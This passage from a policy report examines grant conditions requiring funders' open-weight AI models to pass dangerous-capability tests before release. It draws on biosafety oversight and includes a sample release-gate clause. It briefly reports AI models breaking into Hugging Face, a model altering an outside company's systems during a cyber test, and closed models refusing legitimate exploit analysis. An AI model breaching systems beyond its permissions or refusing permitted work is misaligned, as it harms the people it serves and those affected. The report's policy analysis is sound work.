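The inspector general found that NIH could conclude that virus growth had passed the limit only because it received the late report, and that NIH did not follow up on that report until nearly two years after it was due. The audit also criticised NIH for giving EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply. EcoHealth disputed the breach, saying that it had reported the relevant data in an earlier progress report and that NIH had misread the measurements. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it.

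The EcoHealth case took more than five years from the missed deadline to the final penalty. Some of the delay came from the pandemic and the political fight over its origins, so it may not be typical. But the problem went undetected for an ordinary reason, which is that a report didn't arrive and nobody followed up. The work was also hard to inspect, because NIH had a direct agreement only with EcoHealth, and the Wuhan institute did not hand over the laboratory notebooks that NIH asked for.

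The 2026 policy would shorten some of these delays by requiring notice within 24 hours, and its rules on foreign research would probably have barred the partnership. But it still relies on researchers to report, so a laboratory that misunderstands or hides its own results can go unnoticed for years.

### Criticisms and replies

#### Unclear scope

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a researcher could look up the pathogen on a list. Now the researcher has to predict whether an experiment could have serious consequences for society, and reasonable scientists will disagree about that. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, similarly finds some of the key wording in the DNA policy vague. He also worries that an attacker could order fragments from several suppliers and join them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays his comments from the journal *Science*.

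The reply is that a clear list misses whatever is not on it. The original list of 15 agents contained no coronaviruses, so EcoHealth's experiments fell outside it. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of scientific societies, Cobb (2026) identifies the move from a list to a judgement about consequences as the central change. The reply is convincing up to a point, but a vague test needs worked examples and someone to answer questions. The guidance that agencies were supposed to issue by November was meant to provide both.

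#### The compliance burden

Every institution with federal life sciences money has to run annual training, keep records and evaluate all its life sciences research against the definitions. The policy is unclear about which institutions need a review committee. One section requires a committee at institutions whose federally funded work has gain-of-function potential, and another requires one at any institution that receives federal life sciences funds. Under the second section, a small college with one grant on plant roots would need a five-person committee.

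Esvelt expects the DNA policy to add a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much in so little time. A single review body is probably simpler than separate reviews at each agency, and few projects are likely to reach it. But the large majority of researchers, whose projects won't need review, will still have to do the paperwork.

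#### No reach over private work

The July policy has only limited effect beyond federally funded research. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must tell their main funder each year about any gain-of-function research that others pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, though it warns that not doing so may affect their chances of funding later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

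The DNA policy has the same gap. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, as NTI points out. Gronvall adds that the policy applies only in the US, covers benchtop machines only if they are new, and does not address other ways of modifying pathogens.

The main reply is that buying power spreads the rule beyond grantees. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US screening requirements to keep access to the American market. This is plausible for DNA, where federally funded laboratories are important customers. The argument hardly applies to open AI models, because people download them for free and the companies that release the weights don't need a research council's business.

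A grant condition can also make a later law easier to pass. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with DNA manufacturers and scientists in June 2026 that called for mandatory screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress would require it. Suppliers already had experience with the 2024 framework, which may have made a universal rule less alarming, although the industry's earlier voluntary screening probably mattered at least as much.

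#### Changing rules

Because the conditions rest on executive policy, a new administration can replace them. This has happened twice, and the 2024 pathogen policy never had time to work. Frequent changes waste the work institutions do to comply and encourage institutions to delay doing more. A research council's own award terms may be more stable, since a signed agreement usually lasts for the whole project.

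### What transfers to AI models

Biology funders already set conditions on how researchers communicate their results. Under the July policy, a mitigation plan can include notifying a journal before submission and managing how the team shares information. Researchers may therefore have to accept limits on publication to get funding, though the policy also stresses the importance of sharing results. Requiring safety tests before grantees release model weights would be stricter, but it would not be a new kind of condition for a public funder to impose.

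Review of general-purpose models has to be timed differently. Reviewers can judge a biology experiment, or a model of viruses, proteins or toxins, from the proposal because its purpose is clear from the start. For a general-purpose model, review before funding has the same limit as Stanford's ethics panel, so the funder also needs the screening results after training. The 90-day target would be long for a model team. CAISI took three weeks on GLM-5.2, which suggests that a month is enough.

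Negative answers need more checking than the July policy requires. US agencies fund far too much biology to audit every "no", but a research council funds few enough large models that someone could rerun part of the screen on each one the developer reports as safe. If the council can audit only a sample, it should set a minimum audit rate as well as a maximum.

EcoHealth's experience supports numerical triggers, provided that the award also defines the measurement. A term that said "stop if the model shows dangerous cyber ability" would lead to the same argument about what the data meant. The award should name the test, the comparison model and the number of attempts, and the developer should have to send the raw scores whether or not they reach the trigger. A missing report would then block the release without anyone having to chase it.

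Under the DNA rule, suppliers first vouched for themselves, and the government later decided to verify the screening tools and publish a list of approved suppliers. From the start, an AI funder could avoid relying on weak attestations by accepting only tests that a body such as CAISI or AISI has checked. It would have to arrange these checks before the requirement took effect, or finished models would wait for a reviewer, as the paused biology projects did.

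Following the 1976 guidelines, a testing requirement could handle mixed funding by covering every open-weight model an institution releases, whoever paid for it. The July policy also counts funding for research infrastructure as research, and a similar definition would cover OMAI. But a funder providing a small share of the budget would then set testing terms for all of the institution's open-weight models, and some institutions would turn the money down.

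The threat of losing funds would deter some recipients more than others. A university that depends on federal grants in many departments has a lot to lose from a five-year ban. The prospect of a later ban is a weak deterrent for Ai2, whose main backer is a private foundation, and for a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM, which may dissolve when its project ends.

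## How could a funder write and enforce a testing condition?

Most funders of open models could write a testing condition into their next awards without a change in the law. The condition would add most for models below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, because the AI Act does not require developers to test those for dangerous capabilities. The condition has to take effect before the developer releases the weights, because the standard penalties for breaking a grant agreement cannot undo a release.

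### What each funder may require

#### US agencies

NSF and other US agencies follow the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for grants and cooperative agreements (2 CFR Part 200). An agency can write a testing requirement into the call for proposals and the terms of every award in a programme. Under Section 200.208, it can also add "specific conditions" for a particular recipient, such as one with a poor record. It may then require extra reports or withhold permission to start the next phase of a project until it has evidence of acceptable performance.

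That is very close to a release gate, if the award treats publishing the weights as a phase. But section 200.208 deals with recipients that look risky, and the agency has to lift the condition once the recipient fixes the problem. NSF should therefore put a rule for all large models into its programme terms.

US agencies already attach grant conditions that have much less to do with the research than safety testing would. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* reports that NIH and NSF have added terms on diversity programmes, foreign influence and other federal priorities, some of which apply to a whole institution.

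The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the conditions a government funder can attach to a grant. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may choose which activities its money supports, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. NSF could therefore require Ai2 to measure a funded model and report the scores, but it could not require Ai2 to declare that open models are dangerous.

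A release gate is harder to defend because it delays publication. In 1991 a federal district court ruled for Stanford University in a dispute over a contract that let NIH stop researchers on an artificial-heart project from publishing preliminary findings. The court found the grounds for refusal too vague. US courts have also treated computer source code as speech, but they have not settled whether model weights should be treated the same way.

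A careful agency would therefore restrict only the weights, not papers about the model, and base any refusal on numbers in the award. It should also limit the rule to models its own money helped build. The 1976 biosafety guidelines cover privately funded work at a grantee's institution, but they mostly govern laboratory containment. A rule against publishing privately funded models would be much easier to challenge.

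#### The European Commission

The Commission uses one standard grant agreement, with variations, for Digital Europe and Horizon Europe. Article 14 requires recipients to meet high ethical standards and obey the relevant law, and Article 13 protects sensitive information. Neither mentions tests of AI models, so the Commission could not confidently rely on them to stop a release. Article 13 would still help keep the hazardous details of a test report confidential.

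The testing duty belongs in the agreement's first annex, which describes the work. The Commission can list the test report there as a deliverable due before the consortium publishes a model. If the consortium doesn't deliver the report, the Commission can reduce the grant.

#### Foundations

A private foundation has the most freedom, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. It can agree to any lawful term with a recipient. It can stop paying or sue for breach of contract, but its remedies are weaker than those of a US agency, which can bar the recipient from other funders' money.

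### What the EU AI Act already requires

The AI Act can apply to developers anywhere who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so being American or Swiss does not exempt OLMo or Apertus. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and research on a model before it reaches the market. A university can therefore train and study a model without meeting the Act's duties. The exemption probably ends when the university publishes the weights for anyone to use, because the Act counts a direct download as a way of placing a model on the market.

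Open-source developers who use a free licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are also exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but none of these requirements involves testing for danger.

The testing duties apply only to systemic-risk models, which the open-source exemption doesn't cover. Developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can place a smaller model in this category based on the model's abilities or reach. But the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release.

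Apertus 1.5 and Olmo 3 are both below the compute threshold. Unless the Commission designates them, a grant condition would go beyond what the Act requires of their developers.

A testing condition would add even more for biology models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much compute, but it generates DNA, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models probably do not cover it. For the EU's planned frontier model, which may cross the systemic-risk threshold, the condition would mainly add the release gate.

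### A sample clause

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should open advanced models only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. It says funders should act, alongside developers and investors. The clause below is an illustration that no funder uses, and it is less strict than the report's proposal. It lets developers publish a model unless it does badly on specific tests, which the funder would list in an annex with the cut-off scores.

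1. *Models.* This clause applies to every AI model of a type listed in the annex, including checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, that the Recipient or its partners train with money, staff or computing time from this award.
2. *Tests.* Before publishing any weights, the Recipient must run the annex's tests on a version that does not refuse requests. If a score reaches the first cut-off, the Recipient must also run a worst-case fine-tuning test in that field. A model that designs or predicts viruses, proteins or toxic chemicals always needs the fine-tuning test.
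3. *Report.* Whatever the results, the Recipient must send the Funder the raw scores, the methods and a checksum of the weights tested. It must publish the report, without hazardous details, alongside the weights.
4. *Deadline.* The Recipient may publish the weights 10 working days after the Funder receives a complete report, unless the fine-tuned version reaches the second cut-off.
5. *Tester.* If it does, the Recipient must give the weights to an independent evaluator whom the Funder chooses and pays. The evaluator has 20 working days to report.
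6. *Decision.* The Funder may forbid publication only if the evaluator finds that the fine-tuned model (a) clearly outperforms every available open-weight model on a practical task linked to severe harm and would make a real difference to an attacker, or (b) would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
7. *Appeal.* The Recipient may appeal within 10 working days to a panel of three outside experts, whom both parties choose before signing. The panel has 20 working days to decide. The weights stay unpublished until it does.
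8. *Costs.* The Funder pays for all the tests on top of the award. If the evaluator or the panel is late, the Funder also pays the Recipient's reasonable costs of waiting.
9. *Duration.* These duties continue after the award ends, until the Recipient publishes or deletes the model. Anyone who receives unpublished weights from the Recipient must first accept the same duties.

#### Trigger and tests

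The testing requirement depends on the type of model rather than its training compute, because compute is a poor guide to danger. The annex might list language models, software agents, and models of biology or chemistry, and leave out weather models and very small language models.

The tests are in an annex because they will go out of date before the rest of the clause does. The funder should be able to update the annex freely until training starts, but only with the developer's consent after that. Otherwise a team could plan and budget for one set of tests and face another at the end.

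#### Report

The developer cannot release the model without the report. The checksum is a short code that a standard program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. After release, the funder can download the weights, compute the code again and check within minutes whether the published file matches the tested one. Converting the file to another format also changes the code, so a mismatch justifies questioning the developer but doesn't prove a breach.

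#### Tester and deadline

Outside evaluators usually get less time and access than this clause would give them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluation periods before release ranged from zero to more than 20 working days. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

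Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see part of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can see everything and fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access suitable when a release decision depends on the results, as it does whenever the sample clause requires an evaluator.

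Companies worry about white-box access mainly because outsiders could leak their trade secrets. The developer of a fully open model has few secrets to protect because it plans to publish everything. The evaluator still needs secure computers, since a leak of the weights during the review would amount to a release.

If the funder does nothing for 10 working days after a good report, the developer can publish. The developer can't publish just because the evaluator is late, since that would be too risky for a model that has reached the second cut-off. Instead, the funder pays for the delay, which gives it a reason to choose an evaluator with time to spare. At the salary assumed earlier, keeping ten engineers for an extra month would cost about $208,000. If everyone used all the time allowed, a review and appeal would take 50 working days, or ten weeks.

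#### Decision and appeal

In most cases the developer decides whether to release the model, because a funder that had to approve every release would be tempted to delay controversial ones. Requiring a finding from the evaluator also protects the developer from an official who simply dislikes open models. Under part (b), the funder should pass the finding to the government body responsible for biological security before deciding.

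Existing appeal rights mostly concern money. Under the Uniform Guidance, a US agency must let a recipient object when it imposes a remedy for noncompliance. The Commission normally gives recipients 30 days to comment before it reduces a grant. In both cases, the body that made the decision hears the objection first. If the dispute is over whether a fine-tuned model beat its rivals, people who can interpret the test results need to settle it quickly.

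### Hard cases

#### Others paid for most of the model

Suppose a research council pays one postdoctoral researcher who helps a company train a $20 million model. Under the sample clause, that salary makes the entire model subject to the council's testing condition. The company would probably ask the university to take the researcher off the project. The council should accept that, because its money would no longer support an untested model.

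Applying the clause only to funders that pay at least 10 percent of the cost would be less strict, but it would create a loophole. Six public funders could each pay 9 percent, 54 percent in total, without any of them requiring a test.

The bigger practical problem is that several funders may each want their own tests. They should accept one report that meets the strictest of their testing annexes. The developer also shouldn't promise another sponsor a release date that the testing clause might force it to miss.

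#### The team publishes checkpoints during training

Read literally, the clause would require tests on every checkpoint, which could cost more than training the model. The annex should therefore let a good result on one checkpoint cover all earlier ones from the same training run. The final model is normally the most capable, so a team that publishes its checkpoints at the end needs to test only once.

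A team that wants to publish checkpoints during training could test the model each time the amount of training doubles and again at the end, then publish everything up to the checkpoint it tested. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens, that could mean tests at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 17 trillion. Six rounds are manageable because the team can reuse most of the comparison scores, but some checkpoints would come out later than they do now.

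#### A partner works in another country

OpenEuroLLM's participants include the University of Oslo, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform. Norway is not in the EU, but this is an easy case for enforcement because participants in an EU grant sign up to the same agreement, wherever they are. If a partner published untested weights, the Commission could act against it directly.

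A testing condition is difficult to enforce against a foreign laboratory that has no agreement with the funder, as in the EcoHealth project. Clause 9 requires such a laboratory to accept the testing duties before it receives any weights, but enforcing them in a foreign court would be slow. The main recipient should therefore keep the final weights on its own computers and give partners remote access until the gate opens. Partners could still run experiments but would find it harder to copy the model.

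#### The project ends before the release

A funder loses most of its influence when it makes the last payment. US agencies can still disallow costs and recover money after they close an award, but they have no further payments to withhold. A consortium may also dissolve, leaving several members with copies of an unpublished model.

Under Clause 9, the duty to test continues for whoever holds the weights. The funder also has to keep its promise to pay for the tests, which may mean setting money aside in a separate contract with the evaluator before the award closes. If a developer can't pay to test an old model and nobody else will, the model should stay unpublished.

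#### Someone fine-tunes the model later

The clause covers the recipient's own later versions if the award helped pay for them. Deciding which changes are big enough to need new tests is harder. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rule based on compute, under which another company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

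That rule would be too lax for a grant. The larger Apertus 1.5 trained on only about 13 percent more tokens than the first version, yet it did better on nearly every benchmark. The annex should instead require the cheap screen for every new version, except after small changes such as teaching a model to summarise court records.

No grant condition can bind a stranger who fine-tunes the published weights, so the clause relies on the worst-case test for that risk.

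### Why clawing back money is not enough

When a recipient breaks the terms of a US award, the agency can first impose specific conditions, such as more reporting. If these can't fix the problem, it can withhold payments, refuse to cover the costs of the activity concerned, suspend or end the award, start proceedings to bar the recipient, or refuse new money for the project. *Remedies for noncompliance*, in the online federal code (eCFR), also allows "other legally available remedies". Using these remedies after an untested release would not take the model's weights offline.

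The threat of repayment deters some recipients, but a small nonprofit may have already spent the money, and a company that badly wants the model could offer to cover the penalty. A developer that had to return its grant whenever its published model turned out to be dangerous would have a strong reason not to look for problems after release. Funders should therefore demand repayment for skipping a test or lying about it, but never for a bad result that was honestly reported.

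Staged payments take effect earlier. If a funder held back 10 percent of a $5 million award until it received a complete test report, the developer would lose $500,000 by skipping a screen that costs a small fraction of that. The funder has to plan staged payments from the start.

US agencies can check individual payments because grant recipients draw down their money in portions. Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department wants grantees to ‘defend the spend’* reports that from 1 November 2026 the department's grantees must justify each payment request in at most 255 characters. Under a related arrangement, the Labor Department has used written justifications for 7,600 payments worth $2 billion and flagged only six. Such a short justification wouldn't be enough to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a funder of open models would have only a few payments to review and could read an entire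 test report before each.

The release gate is the strongest tool because it withholds what the developer wants most. But it is only a promise, and one person with the right password could upload the weights overnight. The developer can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve any upload, one of them from outside the training team. It should also tell the funder the planned release date, so the funder has time to seek a court order if the report is missing. A computing centre that funds a model, such as CSCS, can also refuse the team's next request for machine time.

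Lying about the tests needs a harsher penalty than being late with them. Hunton notes that some grant certifications already expose US universities to claims under the False Claims Act. A developer that knowingly reported invented scores to get a payment could face the same risk.

### What happens when the politics change?

An administration can rewrite the terms set by a previous one. NIST provides a recent example. In 2023 it invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a consortium on testing AI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which isn't a grant but also sets terms with a government agency. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed 17 areas of expertise that members could contribute, including AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

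In February 2025, Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* that the Trump administration was targeting NIST's AI Safety Institute in mass firings of new employees. The next month, WIRED reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of members and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In April, Whitford (2025) reported for MLex in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

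NIST's pages confirm the new wording but not that it dates from March 2025. The membership page, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, lists 11 areas. Seven of the original 17 are missing, including red teaming and the three that WIRED named. One of the 11 is new, and NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in five of the others. In May 2026, NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

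The testing work continued after NIST dropped the word "safety". Methods for testing and evaluating AI are still on the list, and NIST restarted a task group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to say how much else changed. A funder that wants its clause to last should therefore name the measurement and the harm, such as a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The sample clause doesn't use the word "safety".

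An administration can also end the award itself. The Uniform Guidance already lets an agency terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law and the award's terms allow. In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 agencies proposed a rewrite of the guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rewrite would require every award to include the termination provisions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026).

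A stopgap spending law of 2 September bars the budget office from finalising the rewrite before 11 December 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. The office was still planning consultations in November, according to The Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026). The office might still change the proposal, so NSF should be ready to revise any clause it writes this autumn.

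Clause 9 would still bind a developer whose award ended early, unless the agency waived it. Funders should have to publish any waiver with their reasons, which would at least make it harder to drop the requirement quietly. A second funder with the same clause offers better protection. If the Fund for Science and Technology included the clause in its own awards to Ai2, NSF could drop its version and Ai2 would still have to test the models they both funded.

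## Are there better arrangements than a condition on every grant?

There are better arrangements for most publicly funded models. A full testing condition makes sense for the few projects that could lead their field. For the rest, a funder can get most of the benefit from a short published report or a free testing service. A law covering every developer would reach far more models than any grant term, but Congress has not passed one, and the leading US bill focuses on the largest companies. Most writing on these options is about regulation, so applying its arguments to grants is an inference.

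| Arrangement | Models it covers | Can it stop a release? | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | None | No | Anyone who chooses to |
| Disclosure of whatever was tested | Every funded model | No | Developer |
| Testing for the most capable projects | A few funded models | Yes | Developer and outside evaluator |
| Free testing service | Funded models whose developers accept | Only if the award makes it compulsory | Evaluators the funder pays |
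| One legal rule | Every developer's models above a legal threshold | Depends on the law | Developer, evaluator or government |

### No requirement

A funder could reasonably leave testing to others, because anyone can examine an open model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that only a company's own staff can see the inner workings of its closed models. It warns that US rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that makes a similar argument. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions on open models" and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

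James Landay of Stanford HAI agrees with the letter's aim but thinks open weights are not enough. Without the training data and code, outsiders can observe what a model does but can only guess why. Stanford HAI's standard is the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools, and either the training data or an auditable account of it. OLMo and Apertus probably come close to this standard. If Landay is right, a funder that requires full openness already gets much of the scrutiny that testing would provide.

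Neither Landay nor the signatories were discussing grant terms. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. NVIDIA, NSF's partner in OMAI, is a signatory, so NSF might find the company more willing to pay for shared tests than to accept a rule that models must pass tests before release.

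Brookings also gives a practical example of the value of open models. After OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked Anthropic's closed models to help analyse the attack. Those models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. The staff then turned to a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. This is a good reason not to make public developers train their models to refuse more, but it isn't an argument against capability tests, which don't change the model.

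The main objection to having no requirement is that outsiders can start testing a model only when they have its weights, and by then everyone else has them too. Defenders can reply that these models are far behind the leaders, so finding a problem late does little harm. Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 1.5 are far behind, but Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems. If public money achieved that, the gap that makes it safe to have no requirement would disappear.

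### Disclosure of whatever was tested

Under this arrangement, the developer publishes whatever tests it ran and what they found, and can still release the model. Disclosure costs little and delays nothing. Because it gives the funder no veto, a US agency would face fewer free-speech problems than with a release gate. Disclosure could also make existing results public. Spiez Laboratory received early access to Apertus 1.5 to evaluate weapons risks, but the public has not seen its conclusion. A disclosure term could have required at least a sentence on whether the laboratory's experts agreed with the developers.

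The example checklist that comes with the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is a suitable form. It lists questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release.

If funders require only disclosure, a team that tested nothing has nothing to disclose. The rule could even discourage testing, because only a team that looks for dangerous abilities can have a bad result to publish. Company practice isn't reassuring either. The Centre for Future Generations reported in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing one.

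A funder can fix this by listing the tests on the form and requiring the developer to write "not run", with a reason, beside any it skipped. Reviewers of the team's next proposal could then see which tests it skipped. But a form with a fixed list is already close to a testing requirement, and for a large project the funder may as well require the cheap screen. Disclosure alone is best for the smallest awards.

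### Testing only for the most capable projects

Worst-case fine-tuning and outside review are too expensive to use on every model, so a funder could require them only where a dangerous result is plausible. In 2024, *Recommendations*, from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, gave the US government similar advice. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, but it advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before developers release the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. The advice covered all developers, whoever funded them.

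The Centre for Future Generations wants openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay freely downloadable. A frontier model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank control access. Others could work with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

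The centre groups funders with developers and investors because they provide the capital that makes advanced models possible. It asks public and philanthropic funders to support research on safeguards that still work after people download and modify a model. It also asks funders and universities to prioritise work on which parts of an AI system contribute most to real-world risk, and to invest in methods for evaluating releases, red-teaming and sandboxed access for researchers. Although a testing condition follows naturally from its argument, the centre does not ask funders to make testing a term of the grants that pay for models. It places the duty to assess a model before release on the developer.

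But a funder has to pick the most capable projects before the models exist, and size is a poor guide to capability. NTIA notes that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was too small to count as a risky model under a 2023 presidential order, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks. It adds that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

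A better method is to select projects for testing by subject when making the award and by screening score after training. Closed models also give some warning of what to test. NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". The Manhattan Institute reports that AISI found the best open Chinese models to be four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Many grants last for years, so a list of tests fixed at signing would be out of date before the model was finished. The funder should therefore update the list just before training starts, using the latest results from closed models.

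### A testing service for every grantee

Small teams would benefit most from a testing service that the funder pays for and offers free to all its grantees. The service would run the same tests on each model, so the results would be comparable, and it could keep its test questions private. Fully open projects especially need private tests because they publish nearly everything they use.

Such a service could use a test like DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US testing centre CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, and experts with doctorates reviewed them. Scale held the data back so that no model would see the questions during training. It tested about 30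 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, while the best got about 67 percent. A testing service with access to the questions could compare a new public model with these scores without rerunning the other 30.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this service for grantees, but several groups want something similar. The letter's signatories ask for public investment in evaluation frameworks, and NTIA recommended grants and computing time for outside research on the risks of open models.

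Finding a stable organisation to run the service would be hard. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, published by América TeVé. One percent of OMAI's budget, spent on evaluating one model, would equal about 15 percent of CAISSI's annual funding. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. More recently, a White House office asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, which critics fear could lead to altered or suppressed findings.

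Relying on another country's testers has risks too. The Trump administration asked US developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then withdrew the request in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. An American project that had booked a British evaluation could have lost it at short notice.

A funder can reduce both risks by signing agreements with several evaluators, including private ones, and giving each the right to publish its conclusions. Some developers would accept the service, since the Apertus team invited outside testers without being told to, but a team that expected a bad result would have a good reason to refuse. Funders could therefore offer the service to everyone and make it compulsory for projects whose subject or screening score indicates a need for outside review.

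### One legal rule for all developers

A law could cover companies that never apply for a research grant. In the United States, the government currently reviews advanced models only if developers agree. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

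Open-weight models seem to be exempt even from that. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relies on three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and the White House had not published the framework at the time. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that any reason for supervising closed models applies equally to open ones. It gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems during a cyber test and altered them. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would scrutinize version 1.2 less than a closed model, even though Meta could not recall the weights once they were released.

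MacCarthy answers two common objections to including open models. The first is that users can remove their guardrails. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. This reply is weak because a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and cut off access. Testing an open model without its guardrails answers the objection better.

The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on weights that are already public. MacCarthy answers that a US ban could cover the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary users. The UK AI Security Institute thinks halting downloads can slow a model's spread, although it can't undo the release. But someone planning an attack would be more determined to find a copy. Enforcement after release can therefore limit casual misuse,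 but a review before release could keep a dangerous model from everyone.

#### What has changed since August

There is no public sign that the administration has included open weights in its review. In October its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, but reporting deals with harm after it happens.

Congress has been more active. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before release, and the agency would look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations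 before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

That exception is reasonable for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw if the late review finds a problem, but it would be a mistake for open weights, because nobody can reverse their release. If Congress wants one rule to cover both kinds of model, that rule needs a different default for open weights.

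Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. One of the bill's sponsors describes it as aimed at only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that Representative Lori Trahan had released a new version, which would set a minimum standard and let states go further. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats, Trahan's party, won both chambers in November's elections and will control the agenda from January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

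Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test frontier models and have them independently evaluated. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Requiring the risk to be imminent works poorly for open weights, because an attacker might download a model now, fine-tune it and use it a year later.

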